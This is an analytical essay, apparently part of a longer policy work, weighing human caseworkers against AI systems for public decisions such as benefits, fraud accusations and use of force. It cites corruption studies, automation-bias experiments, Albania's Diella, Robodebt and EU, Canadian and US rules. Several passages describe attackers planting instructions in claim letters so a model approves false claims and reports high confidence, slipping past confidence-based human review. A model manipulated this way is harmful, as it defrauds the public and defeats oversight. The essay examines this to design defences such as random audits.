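Anyone who wants a person to make the final decision assumes either that officials are harder to subvert than software, or that an official who checks a machine's answers will notice when an attacker has changed them. These assumptions need separate evidence, because a caseworker who judges claims well alone may judge them badly after seeing a machine's recommendation.

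### How often officials fail

For its *Global Corruption Barometer* (2021), the campaign group Transparency International surveyed more than 40,000 people in the European Union. Of those who had used a public service in the previous year, 7% said they had paid a bribe. This is only a rough measure of how common bribery is, because some people won't admit to it. Surveys also can't show whether a bribe changed a decision or only sped it up.

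In *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), Marianne Bertrand, Simeon Djankov and colleagues randomly divided licence applicants in Delhi into three groups. They offered one group a bonus for getting a licence quickly, gave another free driving lessons and left the third alone. People offered the bonus were more likely than the third group to get a licence, and more likely to get one without knowing how to drive. These applicants paid private agents, who could get them past the driving test.

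Threats are harder to count because frightened officials have good reason to keep quiet. Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella used a mathematical model in *Plata o Plomo?* (2006), Spanish for "silver or lead", to argue that a gang able to threaten officials can pay them smaller bribes.

Forgers can deceive honest officials too. David White and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students on a similar test, and experienced officers did no better than new ones. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, a federal auditor, reported that its investigator had applied for four passports using counterfeit or fraudulently obtained documents and received all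 four.

The 14% is higher than the 8.5% success rate of attacks on the most vulnerable model in the prompt injection competition described earlier. But comparing faces and resisting injected instructions are different tasks, so these figures don't show whether people or models are easier to fool. An experiment could test this by having the same attackers try to get the same false claims past caseworkers and past a model, but nobody appears to have run one.

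Officials also judge like cases differently, even when nobody is trying to influence them. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that a Colombian asylum seeker in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. American disability insurance, which is closer to the work of the invented benefits agency, has a similar problem. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013), by Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand, estimated that 23% of applicants would get an award from some examiners and a refusal from others.

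This kind of inconsistency is a security problem because it makes corruption harder to detect. If honest examiners disagree about a quarter of cases, a corrupt one can approve many false claims and still seem merely lenient.

### One corrupt official and one subverted model

Suppose the benefits agency had no AI system and employed 300 caseworkers, who each decided about 3,300 claims a year. Each caseworker would have a 1% chance of working for a gang in any given year. On average, three would be corrupt each year, and they would decide about 10,000 claims. If caseworkers became corrupt independently of one another, the chance of more than ten being corrupt in the same year would be below 1 in 1,000.

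Now suppose a single model decides every claim, and there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker gains control of it. The average is still 10,000 compromised claims a year, but on average 99 years out of 100 have none and the other has a million. A treasury could easily absorb the steady loss from corrupt caseworkers. It might still prefer the model if staff would notice a takeover within a day, since a few corrupt caseworkers can go unnoticed for years. For decisions that nobody can undo, the one bad year is a much more serious danger than the steady loss.

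Attackers can also practise on a model if they can get a copy or buy access to the same product. They can try thousands of letters in private and lose nothing when one fails. Approaching an official is riskier. If one official in 100 would take a bribe, and one in 20 of those who refuse would report the offer, a stranger who approaches officials one by one is about five times as likely to be reported as to find a taker. Relatives, old colleagues and agents like those in Delhi reduce this risk because they already know whom to pay.

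Human failures aren't always independent, though. Between 2004 and 2011, a Kentucky lawyer, Eric Conn, paid more than $609,000 to David Daugherty, a judge who heard appeals over American disability benefits. According to the US Department of Justice, the payments covered about 3,149 cases, or less than $200 each, and the decisions in those cases committed the government to more than $550 million in lifetime benefits. Both men pleaded guilty. Two employees in the judge's office noticed the pattern and complained, but the scheme went on for years.

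Daugherty handled about 40 of Conn's cases a month, whereas the benefits agency's system decides about 2,700 claims a day. His colleagues could also see what he was doing. Neither fact did much to protect taxpayers in this case, but a corrupt official has to work at human speed and usually among people who might report him.

A bad rule can make a whole workforce fail at once. During the coronavirus pandemic, one American unemployment programme initially let people certify their own eligibility without proof of past work. GAO estimated in 2023 that unemployment programmes as a whole had lost between $100 billion and $135 billion to fraud, 11% to 15% of everything they paid. Thousands of honest officials could do little about claims that the rules told them to accept. Replacing a model with people therefore probably reduces the risk of a common failure, but by less than the example of 300 independent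 caseworkers suggests.

### Albania's virtual minister

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, calls his country a nation of cousins, where everybody knows somebody. In September 2025 he announced that Diella, an AI system, would join his cabinet and oversee public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported his claims that Diella would be immune to bribes and intimidation and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

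Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, an EFE news agency report in El País. As a new minister, Diella had no staff, building or budget.

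It was also unclear how much power Diella would have. Rama said he was not delegating final decisions to it and that its job was to process data and give quick answers, as quoted in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or enabled a fraud.

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, SPAK, took action against eight people in an investigation of AKSHI. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that the eight included the agency's director and deputy director, who were both placed under house arrest.

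Prosecutors allege that senior AKSHI officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that the group's members kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises these details from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists.

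These are all still allegations. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director but had indicted nobody, and no court had convicted anyone. Courts have since replaced both house arrests with milder measures. The former director must report to the police twice a month and may not leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. She was still under investigation in November 2026.

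A year after the appointment, El País reported that no evidence had emerged that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing. According to IntelliNews, the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

In September 2026 the head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that Diella's procurement project was still in development. Its team had only just finished drafting the technical specifications, so there was not yet much for anyone to misuse.

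39 opposition members of parliament had asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the decrees behind the appointment. The court refused on 8 October 2026, mainly because it found it had no power to review such decrees. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*, the court also reasoned that Diella is a platform without legal personality and never became a member of the cabinet. In the court's view, responsibility for anything a public body does through AI stays with the body or official that the law gave the power to. The court also wanted institutions to be able to suspend a system when someone may have manipulated or compromised its data. One judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had gone beyond what the politicians had asked.

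The plans have since become larger and more cautious. In November 2026 the government presented a centralised procurement model in which AI will analyse risk and prepare documents. Diella will keep a virtual file on every business so that bidders need not gather the same papers each time, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on the tenders. But he now says that losing bidders will be able to check the whole process by hand and that it will not be "closed off on Diella's screen", as quoted in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

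### The people who build and run the system

If the prosecutors are right, the AKSHI case supports Rama's complaint about officials, because the alleged crimes are ordinary ones that people committed without any help from AI. It also shows a weakness in his remedy, since an AI system has no relatives to favor but the people who configure it do. Whoever runs a system that scores bids may be able to change how much price counts, alter the records it reads or edit the log afterwards, even if the model resists every prompt injection.

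Centralising decisions in one AI system can make the people who run it more valuable to a criminal. Suppose a country awards its contracts through 200 panels of three officials, and a gang wants to control every award. It would have to corrupt two people on each panel, or 400 in all. If one system scores every bid, the gang may need only two or three people at the agency that operates it. Erjon Curraj, a specialist in digital government, told OCCRP that even the most advanced system depends on the people who build it, supply its data, maintain it and verify its results. He wants to know who controls the data and who guarantees its integrity.

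A small group is also easier to watch than 400 people spread across a country. The agency could require two people to approve any change to the scoring, and send a copy of every log to an auditor whom its managers can't overrule. Rama's promise of manual checks would help more, if the government keeps it. A losing bidder who has the rules, the bids and the scores can recalculate the result without trusting AKSHI or Diella. Recalculating is much easier for a criterion such as price than for the quality of a design.

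The case doesn't show whether AI makes tenders cleaner or dirtier, since there is no public sign that Diella has judged one. It also doesn't show that corrupt officials build corrupt software. The only reported benefit comes from Diella's more modest job of helping people apply for documents on the online portal. This ended the old practice of bribing officials to issue documents quickly, according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which drew on reporting by The New York Times. Software can reduce petty bribery without having authority over anything, by letting people apply without meeting an official.

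### Whether reviewers notice a wrong answer

Many governments hope to combine the strengths of people and machines by having a person review what the machine proposes. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, or to overlook what the machine doesn't point out.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it wrongly told them to act, they followed its advice about 65% of the time, even though it was contradicted by other instruments that the researchers had told them were always correct.

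Professionals, like students, can be misled by wrong suggestions from an AI system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

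Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc got a more reassuring result for public decisions in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction about a case that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This suggests that officials don't give advice extra weight because it comes from a machine, at least in the Netherlands, where a scandal over wrongly accused benefit claimants had recently made algorithms notorious. It doesn't show that they question advice enough, since a reviewer who defers equally to software and to colleagues will still approve what a subverted system recommends.

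*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combining the two tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. A person may well be the better judge of a claim that an attacker has manipulated, but the reviewer doesn't know which claims those are.

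The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a fault in a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on a child-protection hotline there decide which calls to investigate, and the tool gives them a risk score for each call. The fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

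These staff had independent information because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. A reviewer in the benefits agency who sees only the system's summary has no such information. The agency could show the reviewer the claimant's documents and ask for a provisional answer before revealing the system's recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) found that measures of this kind reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did. Participants liked these measures less, and using them takes time.

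None of these experiments involved an attacker. The errors were accidental or invented by the researchers, and nobody had designed them to convince a reviewer. A gang that knew a person would read its letters would write them to persuade both the person and the model. Error rates under attack could therefore be higher than in the laboratory, although a clumsy injected instruction might be obvious to anyone who read the letter.

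### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and bring in their own biases. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it acceptable to adopt systems that would otherwise face more resistance. An agency can answer any complaint about a flawed algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that person, who had little chance of preventing it.

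Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all for a given decision and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee the system as planned. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The first step of his argument is, if anything, stronger for security than for ordinary errors, because an attacker tries to produce the mistakes that a reviewer will miss. An official who accepts a risk because "a human checks every decision" often does not know how many bad decisions the human would catch.

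The Allegheny study shows that some reviewers do catch a machine's errors in real work, so Green's conclusion can't hold everywhere. But the study fits his remedy, because it is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce before they rely on oversight.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue instead that correcting errors is only one of several jobs a person might do. An official can also stop a system in an emergency, explain a decision, treat the person affected with respect, or slow the process down. A reviewer who rarely spots a doctored letter might still be worth having for one of these reasons. They too criticise lawmakers who add a person without deciding what the person is for. The benefits agency would need different staff for different jobs, since explaining refusals to claimants takes time and tact, while halting all payments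 takes authority and a view of the whole system.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers may be incompetent or corrupt and asks how to organise them so that this matters less. He borrows from democratic institutions, which are designed without assuming that office-holders are good. His proposals include limited terms and collective decisions. Rotating reviewers and requiring two of them to decide large awards would make bribing any one of them less worthwhile. It would also take more of the agency's staff time, which is already scarce.

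### Ten minutes on each claim

Suppose the benefits agency has a person spend ten minutes reviewing each of its 1,000,000 claims. This would take about 167,000 hours a year, the work of about 100 full-time staff. At £25 an hour it would cost £4.2 million, a third of the £12.5 million that the system saves, so the agency could in theory afford to review every claim.

Each reviewer would read about 10,000 claims a year, or 45 a day. In the routine case, where 1% of 10,000 attacks succeed, the system makes 100 false awards a year, or one for each reviewer. Few people could stay alert for something they see once a year. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects on a screen, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one,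 and 30% when one image in 100 did. False awards would be 100 times rarer still, at about one claim in 10,000.

Airports deal with this problem by inserting fake images of weapons into screeners' work. The red team's false claims would give the benefits agency's reviewers similar practice, and the share the reviewers caught would be the kind of evidence Green wants.

Even poor reviewers could detect a reusable attack. If they recognise only one false award in 20, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they miss all of the first 100 is about 0.6%. Stopping the attack at that point would cut the expected loss from £30 million a year to £60,000. Random audits would limit the loss to about £300,000, but they would cost £1 million, compared with £4.2 million for full review. Full review is therefore poor value if the agency only wants to stop theft. It also gives individuals little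 protection, because reviewers this weak would correct only about one in 20 wrongful refusals caused by an attack.

Heavy workloads can also reduce the time reviewers spend on each case. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used an automated system to reject more than 300,000 payment requests over two months. According to the report, a doctor signed off on every refusal but spent an average of only 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

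The cheaper arrangement is to review only the claims that the system marks as doubtful. If it flags 5%, the reviews would take about 8,300 hours a year, which five people could do for roughly £208,000. This is a sensible way to catch ordinary mistakes, because a system that works properly will often report low confidence on the claims it gets wrong. It is a poor defence against an attack, because a letter that makes the model answer "eligible" may also make it report certainty, and the claim then never reaches a reviewer. The reviewers would spend the year on difficult but honest claims, and their failure to find any attacks might be mistaken for evidence that there had been none.

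The agency can prevent this by not letting the model decide which cases people review. Ordinary code could flag every award above a certain size, or every letter from a doctor who has signed an unusual number that month. The same five people could also spend half their time on random audits, which an attacker can't avoid by deceiving the model.

The number of reviewers also determines how many claims the agency can decide after it discovers an attack and switches the system off. Deciding a claim from scratch takes half an hour longer than letting the system do it. At that rate, 100 reviewers could decide about a third of the agency's claims in a year, while five could decide fewer than 2%.

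## Which public decisions can bear the remaining risk

If an attack forces a benefits agency to switch off its AI system, ordinary enquiries can wait a week, but a claim from a household with no income can't. Decisions also differ in how much damage a compromised system can do before anyone switches it off. A government therefore has to judge each kind of decision separately, even if one model could make them all.

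### Six features of a decision

How much risk of attack a decision can bear depends mainly on six things:

- the worst harm that one decision can do
- how many decisions a single fault affects
- whether anyone can undo the harm
- how soon the harm becomes visible
- whether an independent record shows what the right decision was
- what an attacker gains from a wrong decision

The table applies them to four decisions.

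| | Routing enquiries | Granting a benefit | Accusing a claimant of fraud | Ordering the use of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | An urgent message goes unread | A false award of £2,000, or a household without income | Debt, prosecution and disgrace for an honest person | Deaths of people who posed no threat |
| Reach of one fault | Every message | Every claim | Every claimant on file, past or present | Every weapon with the same software |
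| Can anyone undo it? | Usually | Mostly, by recovering or paying the money | The debt, but often not the distress | No |
| How soon it shows | Within days | Refusals soon, false awards perhaps never | At once to the accused, later to the agency | At once, but too late |
| Independent record | The original message | Good for income and identity, poor for questions of judgement | Payslips and bank statements, if the claimant kept them | Rarely available in time |
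| Attacker's gain | Little | £2,000 per award | Harm to an enemy, or cover for a real fraud | Military or political advantage |

A fault that affects many decisions does far more harm if it also stays hidden. If an attacker subverts every decision the benefits system makes, staff will have about 2,700 to correct if they notice within a day and more than 80,000 if they notice after a month.

A good result on one feature does not always make up for a bad one on another. For example, a wrongful killing is visible at once, but seeing it helps little because nobody can reverse it.

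Of the four, routing enquiries can best bear the risk. Misdirecting a message usually delays the reply by a few days, and staff can read the original and send it on. The exception is a message from someone in danger, so the agency could use ordinary code to send staff every message that mentions eviction or self-harm, regardless of the model's recommendation.

An agency can accept the remaining risk of letting an AI system grant some benefits. It can absorb a few hundred false awards of £2,000, and it can check income and identity against other records. The case is weaker for automating an award worth £200,000 over a lifetime, or one that depends on whether back pain prevents someone from working. Refusals need stronger safeguards than awards, because the loss from a wrong refusal falls on one household instead of the treasury.

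Accusations of fraud are more dangerous, partly because a gang wants the system to overlook its claims, while a hostile state might want it to accuse thousands of honest people. A system could still suggest which files an investigator should open, as long as the investigator also opens some at random and examines the original evidence before contacting anyone.

An order to use force scores worst on nearly every feature. The best case for automating such an order is missile defence, where the target is an object and people may die if the system waits for a human decision. Mistakes can still kill people, as in March 2003, when an American Patriot system near the Iraqi border classified a returning British Tornado jet as a hostile missile. The Patriot crew, who had very little time to decide, fired and killed both airmen. Nobody had attacked the system, and a human made the final decision.

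### What one repeated error cost in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to calculate debts by an unlawful method that the government had chosen. Nobody subverted the software, but an attacker who slipped a similar rule into a debt system could do similar damage. The scheme also shows how slowly a government may undo an error that it has repeated hundreds of thousands of times.

The government launched Robodebt in mid-2015 to find people it had supposedly overpaid, in some cases as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. It relied on "income averaging". Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. The tax office knew only the annual total of A$26,000. Spread over 26 fortnights, that total would make it seem that the student had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits and reporting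 no income. The student would receive a debt notice despite having reported everything correctly.

Australia's robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The same article put the number of victims at 433,000, but a later government put it at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

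The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reported that Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices and was confident there had been other similar tragedies. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces a passage in which she wrote that, on the evidence before her, welfare fraud was minuscule.

The error was visible long before the government stopped it. The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued to raise debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. If the notices went out at a steady rate, about two-thirds of them went out after that criticism.

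In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The New Daily reported that almost 200,000 people still had to wait until October 2022 for a resolution, more than seven years after the scheme began. The commission published its findings in July 2023 but sealed a chapter that recommended investigating politicians and public servants. That chapter came out nearly two and a half years later, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

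Robodebt weakens the assumption that an agency will stop an attack once someone notices it. People who received false debt notices could see the mistake immediately, but they had no power to halt the scheme, and those with that power defended it. An agency that relies on early detection therefore needs a rule for when it must stop, such as suspending all debt notices if staff overturn more than 5% of a random sample.

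The case also shows that an independent record must contain the facts the decision depends on. The tax office's figures were independent of the claimant and probably accurate, but an annual total can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Payslips could, but the people accused had to find them, sometimes years later.

### The European Union's lines

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Under Article 9, the system's provider, usually the company that built it, must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them through design "as far as technically feasible". According to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard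 and for the system as a whole. The provider must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds set in advance.

The article sets no figure for acceptable risk and doesn't specify who judges it. Because the duty falls on the provider, a private supplier may be the first to judge how much risk benefit claimants should bear. The public body that uses the system has a separate duty to assess its effect on fundamental rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

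Scholars disagreed about the wording while the law was still a draft. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original approach unworkable and argued for a reasonableness test that weighs costs and benefits, with guidance from regulators and a larger role for the people affected. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using established principles to interpret acceptable residual risk, including ALARP, the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. Under this interpretation, a supplier could not call a risk acceptable just because reducing it would cost somewhat more than the benefit.

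Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an answer and stop the system. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border work.

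Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures against attackers who corrupt training data or design inputs to make a model fail. This standard allows systems that are not fully secure, but it doesn't specify which weaknesses are tolerable. According to the EU's 2026 amending regulation, providers can meet some of these duties by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products.

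None of the three articles yet binds the supplier of a benefits system. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies need were late. EDRi, a European digital rights group, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the delay postpones important safeguards.

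Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards. A government could therefore automate benefit decisions by passing such a law.

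Adding a person takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the person's involvement is meaningful. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, explains that European guidelines exclude "just a token gesture". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to a credit score because the lender drew heavily on the score, even though the lender made the final decision. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, adds that an organisation should not use human involvement to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

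### Canada's four levels

Canada ties its safeguards more directly to reversibility. Departments complete a questionnaire that places an automated system at one of four impact levels. In the pre-June 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Level I decisions often have brief, reversible effects, and Level IV decisions often have irreversible, perpetual ones. A system may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed amendments that would keep that division. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

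The questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* awards up to 169 points for risk and 77 for measures that reduce it. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for those measures can deduct 15% from its risk score. The boundary between Levels II and III is at about half the maximum score.

Suppose the benefits system scores 95 points for risk, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. The deduction lowers the score to about 81 points, or 48%, which moves the system down to Level II. The department would then no longer need a human to make the final decision.

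The scoring rewards departments for consulting people and protecting data, but those steps may do little to stop prompt injection. The risk that someone will exploit the system is one topic in a group of questions worth at most 22 of the 169 points. A department could therefore receive a low impact level even if its model is easily fooled.

### The American rules and the gaps in all three

The 2025 rules from the US Executive Office of the President apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to critical government services. An agency can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. It might avoid them by arguing that the output was only one factor among several. Agencies must give the people affected access to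 timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate".

The table compares how the AI Act, the Canadian directive and the US rules treat the four decisions.

| Decision | EU AI Act | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing enquiries | Usually not high-risk | Outside if it follows simple legal rules, but covered if the software sorts applications by its own criteria | Usually not high-impact |
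| Granting a benefit | High-risk | Covered | High-impact if the output is a principal basis for the decision |
| Accusing a claimant of fraud | High-risk if used to cut or reclaim a benefit | Covered | High-impact on the same condition |
| Ordering the use of force | Exclusively military systems excluded | Armed forces excluded | Presumed high-impact if it could cause significant injury, but national security systems excluded |

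The Canadian entries draw on the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The guide explains that the directive covers systems that use fixed rules in place of an official's judgement, so it would probably have covered Robodebt. The American rules exclude software that follows only human-defined rules, and the AI Act's introductory text excludes similar systems, so both might have missed Robodebt. To prevent another such scheme, a government should look at what the software decides, whether or not it counts as AI.

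All three sets of rules largely leave out military force, where errors are hardest to reverse. Other policies partly fill the gap. For instance, a US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though it doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

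The clearest agreement to withhold a decision from AI concerns nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House.

The six features help explain why two rival states could agree on this. One wrong decision might kill millions of people, nobody could undo it, and an enemy would have a very strong incentive to interfere. No estimate of a system's average error rate would make such a risk acceptable.

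The statement is not a treaty, however, and it does not define human control or provide a way to check compliance. It leaves states free to use AI in systems that warn a leader of an attack or recommend a response. A leader with only minutes to decide might have little other information, so an attacker who subverted the warning system could influence the decision without controlling any weapons.

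Human control helps most when the person has a reason to doubt the machine. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. An attacker who knew this could have made the system report hundreds. For human control to work against such an attacker, a state needs separate sources of warning, such as satellites and ground radar that don't share software.

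### Accepting a risk on someone else's behalf

A company that uses an insecure system in its own warehouse mostly risks its own money. Any customers it puts at risk can often go elsewhere. The benefits agency risks other people's income, and claimants have no other government to apply to. An official may have the legal power to accept that risk, but the people an attack would harm can still ask why the official's judgement should bind them.

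It makes sense for more senior people to accept larger risks. Canada's 2024 proposals would have an assistant deputy minister approve systems at the two lower levels and a department's most senior official approve those at Level III. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, would approve those at Level IV. Members of Parliament can question ministers in public, and voters can remove them. But benefit claimants are a minority, and a majority may accept a risk that falls mainly on claimants. A vote in Parliament gives a scheme democratic authority but doesn't ensure that it treats them fairly.

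A claimant who must accept an automated decision or go without an income isn't consenting in any useful sense. The GDPR's introductory text warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if one side is a public authority. The benefits agency could offer a real choice by letting people ask for a caseworker. If 5% did so and each case took half an hour, the caseworkers' time would cost £625,000 a year, a twentieth of what the system saves. But the choice would mean little if caseworkers took three months to decide and the software took a day.

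A claimant who knows why the agency refused a claim is more likely to spot a manipulated decision. The reason has to refer to something the claimant can check, such as "your employer reported an income of £1,400 in March". A language model can write a fluent explanation for a decision that an attacker chose, so an explanation written by the model alone provides little protection. Giving reasons also does not help expose false awards.

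An appeal can correct individual mistakes, but an attack may cause more mistakes than the agency can review. If an attacker made the system refuse 50,000 eligible people and all of them appealed, reviewing their cases at four hours each would take 200,000 hours, or about 120 full-time staff for a year. The agency would do better to suspend all the refusals and pay people while it investigated. Australia eventually did something similar when it cancelled every debt calculated by averaging income, without waiting for each person to challenge it. The right to appeal also needs a basis in law. The American rules govern how agencies behave but create no rights for the public, so a person denied the promised review can't rely on those rules alone in court.

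Compensating victims moves some of the cost of an attack back to the government that accepted the risk. If the agency promised £500 to everyone wrongly refused benefits because of an attack, 50,000 refusals would cost £25 million on top of the benefits it already owed. That equals two years of savings from the system, so the finance ministry would have a strong reason to pay for better protection.

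Robodebt shows how far compensation can fall short. Much of the A$1.2 billion settlement consisted of refunds and cancelled debts. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judgment approving the settlement, records a further payment of A$112 million, including legal costs, or less than A$300 for each of 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, but no payment could compensate those who had died.

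### The risk of keeping people in charge

Claimants can't opt out of slow or mistaken caseworkers either. Coglianese and Lai argue that an agency should compare a digital system with the human process it replaces, and their argument applies here too. A minister who rejects an insecure system also accepts the risk of human delays and mistakes on the public's behalf, though usually without formally signing off on it.

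Suppose 500,000 of the agency's million claims come from eligible people. Caseworkers wrongly refuse 2% of them, or 10,000 a year, while the system wrongly refuses 1%, or 5,000. If there is also a 10% chance each year that an attacker makes the system refuse 50,000 eligible people, attacks add an average of 5,000 refusals a year. The system then averages 10,000 wrongful refusals a year, the same as the caseworkers. If staff stop the attack after 5,000 refusals, the system's average falls to 5,500, and claimants are much better off with the system.

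The averages leave out some things that matter to claimants. A year with 55,000 wrongful refusals would overwhelm appeal tribunals and charities that could cope with 10,000 every year. People may also object more strongly to losing their income because the government chose a system it knew criminals could subvert. But someone wrongly refused by a tired caseworker loses just as much, and could complain that the government rejected a system that would have made fewer mistakes.

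Instead of adopting the system or leaving the present service unchanged, the agency could spend £12.5 million, the amount the system would save, on caseworkers to reduce delays and recheck refusals. If it adopts the system and the treasury keeps the savings, taxpayers benefit while claimants bear most of the risk of wrongful refusal. If the agency spends part of the savings on faster payments and a well-staffed appeals office, claimants benefit too. A minister who asks Parliament to accept the system should therefore publish the expected errors and delays under each option, what the worst plausible year would look like, and who would gain or lose. The minister can do that without revealing how an attack would work.
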